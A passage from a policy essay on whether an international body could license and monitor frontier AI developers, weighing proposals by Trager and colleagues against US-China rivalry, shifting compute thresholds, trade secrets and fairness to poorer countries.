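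Arlen would probably pass a law and ask the international body to monitor its few AI firms, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for small states. This would make the world only slightly safer, because nobody in Arlen trains frontier models. The best argument for listing Arlen is that a foreign group might rent computing power through a shell company there, though the cloud provider's home country is better placed to stop that. Arlen's firms could also download an open model before the listing, and they might manage to run it without the cloud companies, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

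### America and China

The countries that resemble Borea hold most of the world's AI capacity. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their top models before release but expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so the United States would fail the licensing standard that Trager and colleagues sketch.

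China and the United States are also building rival coalitions. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The American-led Pax Silica initiative on chip and AI supply chains had 24 signatories by then. At the G7 summit, Amodei called for cooperation on model access and the chip trade that would exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

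Trager and colleagues partly explain how the leading AI states could be brought in. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar rule could persuade the leading AI states to join. They also think the major powers share an interest in preventing catastrophes and keeping dangerous AI from smaller actors. A few states could start the scheme, and others could join as trade pressure grew. But Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and that if one key market left, others might follow. Their plan could survive without China or without the United States, but it is hard to imagine how it could work if both stayed out.

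### Unsettled standards and secret evidence

Reviewers need an agreed standard, but national rules on AI still vary widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions, mostly on manipulation, harm to children and violations of rights, which older laws already banned. Only a few jurisdictions ban dangerous capabilities, though these bans matter most for severe risks. By contrast, the FATF could ask countries to make money laundering a crime because the offence was fairly easy to define.

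Any number in a standard would also soon be out of date. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, licensing models trained with more than 10^24 calculations. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, or about 32-fold in three years (10^1.5). On that trend, a model that cost $32 million to train in 2023 would cost $1 million in 2026, and far more people could build one without being noticed. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold. They also suggest that governments agree on the organisation within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. Three years after the Bletchley summit, governments have agreed on neither the organisation nor the standards.

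Protecting secrets is harder, because a reviewer who learns how a company trains its models could pass the method to a rival state. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspections of companies to each country's own regulator, and international assessors would examine the regulator rather than the models. This would put the assessors in the same position as the IAEA team that in 2007 judged Japan's nuclear regulator "effectively independent" after six days with its staff. For secrets the assessors would still see, Trager and colleagues suggest copying the way the IAEA protects intelligence it receives from members, by clearing few people to see it and penalizing leaks. They admit that this would not fully solve the problem.

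### A list drawn up by rich countries

Poor countries could reasonably object that rich countries wrote the rules, as critics of the FATF's first list did. Ho and colleagues point out that a small club can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Trager and colleagues would give board seats to countries without advanced AI, and mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and business members equal voting power.

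Practical help may win more support than board seats. After a 2016 ICAO audit raised a significant safety concern about Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the concern. Ho and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI or computing power to countries that accept monitoring. That would match what most governments prioritized before the Geneva meeting, and it would give a country like Arlen a reason to accept a review before anyone threatened to list it.
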